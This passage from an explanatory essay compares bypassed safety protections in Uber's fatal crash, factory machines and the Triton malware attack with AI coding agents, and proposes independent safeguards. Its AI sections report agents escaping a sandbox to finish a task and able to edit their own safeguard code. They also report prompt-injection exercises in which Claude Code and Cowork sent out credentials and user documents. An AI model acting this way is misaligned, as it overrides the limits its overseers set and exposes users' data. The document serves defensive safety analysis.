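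In a preliminary explanation quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018), investigators said Uber kept emergency braking off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives more specific reasons. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, so each system might have misread the other's signals. The two systems also shared the brakes, and the brake module had no way to prioritize their commands if both sent them at once. Volvo and Uber disabled the emergency braking to avoid these conflicts.

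Uber's own software was a poor replacement. Because of concerns about false alarms, it waited one second before any emergency braking, so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software didn't brake hard to soften the impact either. The car's data show how this worked out:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected Herzberg. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time the classification changed.
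- 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 miles per hour, the software recognised the emergency and began its one-second wait. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, the operator turned the wheel. The car was moving at 39 miles per hour.

Removing the wait would not have been enough on its own, because the software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second and so needed 1.4 seconds to reach its limit of 7 m/s².

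Volvo simulated its own system in 20 versions of the crash. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 miles per hour, the top speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was meant to work. But a British track test gave similar results, so the system would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

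Uber relied on the operator, who was streaming a television programme on a phone. Until the previous autumn, each test car had carried two people. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that turning off Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection.

Uber resumed testing nine months after the fatal crash, this time with Volvo's braking active. It had moved its radar to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority. Uber also removed the one-second wait, put two people in each car and limited tests to 25 miles per hour. At that speed, it reported no increase in false alarms. The technical conflict was therefore solvable, at least at low speed.

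### Bypassed guards in factories

Factory workers also switch off protection that gets in the way. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers, 839 people, mostly safety specialists, estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, and permanently on 10% of machines. These are estimates from people who chose to respond, not inspection results, but half of them knew of an accident or near-accident that had resulted. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) puts the number of injuries at roughly 10,000 a year.

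Workers seem to defeat safeguards more because of inconvenience than carelessness. About 45% of respondents reported that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which interfere less with the work. Workers most often defeated safeguards during fault-finding, when a fitter often needs to watch the machine move. Needless shutdowns also tempt workers to defeat safeguards.

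Managers often know that machine guards are being bypassed. In companies that tolerated this, respondents estimated that guards were bypassed on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% in other companies. Tolerance may encourage bypassing, or managers may tolerate it because their machines are hard to use with the guards in place.

Even a short bypass can cancel most of what a dependable protection is worth. Suppose a shutdown system fails on one demand in 2,000, which is within SIL 3, and operators bypass it for four days a year. If demands are equally likely on any day, the average probability of failure is

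(361/365) × 0.0005 + (4/365) × 1 ≈ 0.0115

The system now fails on about one demand in 87, which is only SIL 1. The true failure rate may be higher if the bypass is for fault-finding, when something has already gone wrong.

### A connection to the safety controllers

In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers were designed to shut the plant down in an emergency and were separate devices from the ones that ran it. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the malware gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. The FBI attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute.

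Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, citing the security company Dragos, reports that the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, against recommended practice. Somebody had also left the controller's physical key switch in "program" mode, which allows changes to the controller's settings. Separate hardware therefore gave little protection, because an intruder could reach it over the network and the switch did not block changes.

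Nobody was hurt. The fail-safe design worked because the attackers' malware had bugs. These caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, reports that the refinery shut down for several days.

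The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, released a corrected controller in June 2018, although the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use. The FBI's advice to plant owners covers more than software:

- Put the safety system on an isolated network, and use a one-way gateway if other systems need its data.
- Never connect the safety engineers' workstations to any other network.
- Keep the controllers in locked cabinets, control changes to the key position, and audit the keys.
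- Show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode.

The rule about workstations is stricter than the December 2017 guidance from The 61508 Association, which accepts one workstation for both control and safety if it has access protection to prevent inadvertent changes. Access protection of this kind guards against an engineer's mistakes, but an intruder who takes over the workstation may be able to use the engineer's access.

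### Agents that can change their own limits

Triton's attackers had to break in, but a coding agent may already have legitimate access to the code that limits it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical leading AI company, pieced together from developers' public documents. At this company, internal coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards and are technically capable of trying to modify it. The company has left some known ways to disable or evade monitoring unfixed, and it asks the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, the restricted environment the model runs in.

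The picture is a composite that includes some assumptions, so it may not match any one company. But agents do get around their limits in practice. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and that more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid. Even an agent that isn't hostile can do this, because it can treat a limit that blocks its task as another obstacle.

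An agent can also load its settings from untrusted material. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one, a downloaded project could include settings that ran commands before the user agreed to trust it. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read such settings only after the user agrees.

A limit that exists only in the agent's working text is even easier to lose. Summer Yue had instructed an agent to ask before deleting mail, but compaction, which summarises earlier text, apparently removed the instruction. Compaction is a normal part of how agents run, according to the developers' documents behind the composite company, so an instruction can be lost this way on any long task.

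A check can weaken when the same agent writes both the code and the material used to judge it, even if the agent has no access to the check itself. Carlucci and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent writes code, tests and documentation, and later agents and reviewers use these to judge what is normal. If the agent has a systematic blind spot, the tests gradually acquire it too. A human reviewer also tends to read the agent's explanation along with the code, and may then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe. Both effects are plausible, but the researchers had no operational data to measure them.

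### Persuading the person who can lift the limit

Many agents must ask a person before they do anything risky. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of these requests. It also reports that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows, and nuisance alarms have the same effect on plant operators. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may have been harmless.

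An attack can also come through a person. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a harmful instruction among routine steps. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address in 24 of the runs. The approval system was little help because the instruction came from the user. Blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped the attack.

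Asking users for approval less often can make their approval more useful. A sandbox that let Claude Code work freely inside the project folder reduced approval requests by 84%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) similarly moves control from the agent to the filesystem, aiming to improve safety while interrupting the user less.

Claude Code's sandbox has a privileged program outside it that can run a command without the restrictions. A tired user's click or a persuasive prompt may be enough to trigger this. In the first version of Claude Cowork, a product for less technical users, the whole agent ran in a virtual machine and no component could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main program outside because the product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The code the agent writes still runs inside the virtual machine, under the same file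 and network limits.

### When every part works as specified

Leveson, whose work on the Therac-25 opened this account, and later researchers argue that safety engineering focuses too much on component failures. They see accidents as failures of control and say that safety depends on how people, machines and rules interact. Even when every part works, danger can arise because somebody fails to take a necessary action, takes an action in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

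The Tempe crash supports the objection. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, and its software withheld braking as its designers intended. The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

In a similar case, a malicious file led Claude Cowork's agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to connect to Anthropic to work. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. The virtual machine that contained Cowork's agent also prevented companies' security software from monitoring it.

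Calculations based on failure probabilities and common causes can easily miss such cases, because there may be no component failure to count. Carlucci and colleagues instead started from eight hazardous conditions for a company that uses coding agents internally, and turned each into a constraint with a response if it is broken.

| Constraint | Response if it is broken |
|---|---|
| The agent has only the permissions that its current task needs | Revoke the excess before the agent uses it |
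| Somebody or something independent verifies the agent's output before it goes into use | Flag the output and stop it from spreading |
| People can see monitoring data that automated tools have not filtered | Give them the original data |
| Safeguards match the model's actual abilities | Strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
| The agent works only on tasks of a kind that the company has validated | Stop the task or supervise it more closely |
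| Oversight can detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the agent can act | Slow the agent down or hold back its output |
| Tests, monitors and training data are independent of the system they assess | Quarantine them until people can rebuild them from independent sources |
| People can always shut the agent down or undo its changes | Restore this ability before the agent continues with risky work |

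Other constraints cover recovery after harm. For example, if an agent has influenced its own safety tests, the company must discard the tests' conclusions and reassess the agent.

The speed constraint is probably hard to meet. In the developers' documents that give a figure, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds can run 180 in half an hour, and some sessions last all day. A check that blocks actions before they run avoids this delay, but only for actions somebody thought to forbid.

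Independence can also erode through a series of individually reasonable decisions. One set of policies governs the agent's permissions, the monitor's thresholds and the reviewers' duties. Under pressure to get work done, staff may grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Together, these decisions weaken every safeguard. Switching to a new model can have the same effect immediately if the monitors were calibrated for the old one.

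The objection is right that independence isn't sufficient, but independence is still necessary because two of the eight constraints explicitly require it. The constraints also set goals without specifying how to meet them. For example, a company must detect a mismatch between safeguards and abilities, but the constraint doesn't specify how to measure it. The researchers expect that other analysts would produce a different list, and they did not rank the hazards because the necessary data are not public.

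### Keeping protection independent

Separate credentials are the simplest defence against an agent editing its own limits. The agent needs its own account, without permission to change the checker or the checker's rules or log. Claude Cowork, for example, gives each session a restricted token that administrators can revoke without affecting the user's access, and keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine.

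Separate teams protect against shared mistakes and shared incentives. After the Tempe crash, Uber moved its operational safety staff out of the operations department and made them independent of the development and testing teams. The 61508 Association also recommends separate teams, and notes that assessors may need to check whether the teams really worked independently. Likewise, neither an AI agent nor the team that benefits from its speed should have the final say over the agent's limits.

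Under change control, every change to a protection needs a recorded reason, a review and a new test. Somebody also has to be responsible for the rules. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' published frameworks name an executive body that can allow a model's internal use before a full audit, but don't name anyone with matching authority to restrict that use. The companies may have given someone this authority internally, but outsiders can't tell.

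Proof tests find faults in protection that sits idle. A valve that has seized open looks normal until the day it has to close, so engineers trigger the protection deliberately and check that it works from sensor to actuator. If a hidden fault appears at random, it goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average. With λ as the rate of such faults and T as the time between tests,

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

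If a protection develops one hidden fault every 50 years on average, its fault rate λ is 0.02 a year. The probability that it has a hidden fault when it is needed is then 0.01 with annual tests and 0.05 with tests every five years. Postponing tests therefore makes a protection less dependable even if nobody changes it.

Software doesn't wear out, so the formula doesn't apply to it. A software check needs a new test whenever somebody changes the check, the model or the tools around it. The tester can use the agent's account to attempt a harmless action that the rules forbid, and confirm that the action itself fails, not just that the checker records a refusal. Some developers already test learned monitors by instructing an agent to sabotage a piece of code and seeing whether the monitor catches it.

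Operators sometimes have good reasons to bypass a protection, so each bypass needs a named person, a reason and an expiry time. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that AI companies track the number and age of exceptions to their agents' permissions and sandboxes, and show the details to an auditor in confidence. A log of bypasses also shows where the protection itself needs work. If maintenance workers keep defeating the same guard to find faults, the machine probably needs a slow mode that lets them safely watch it move.
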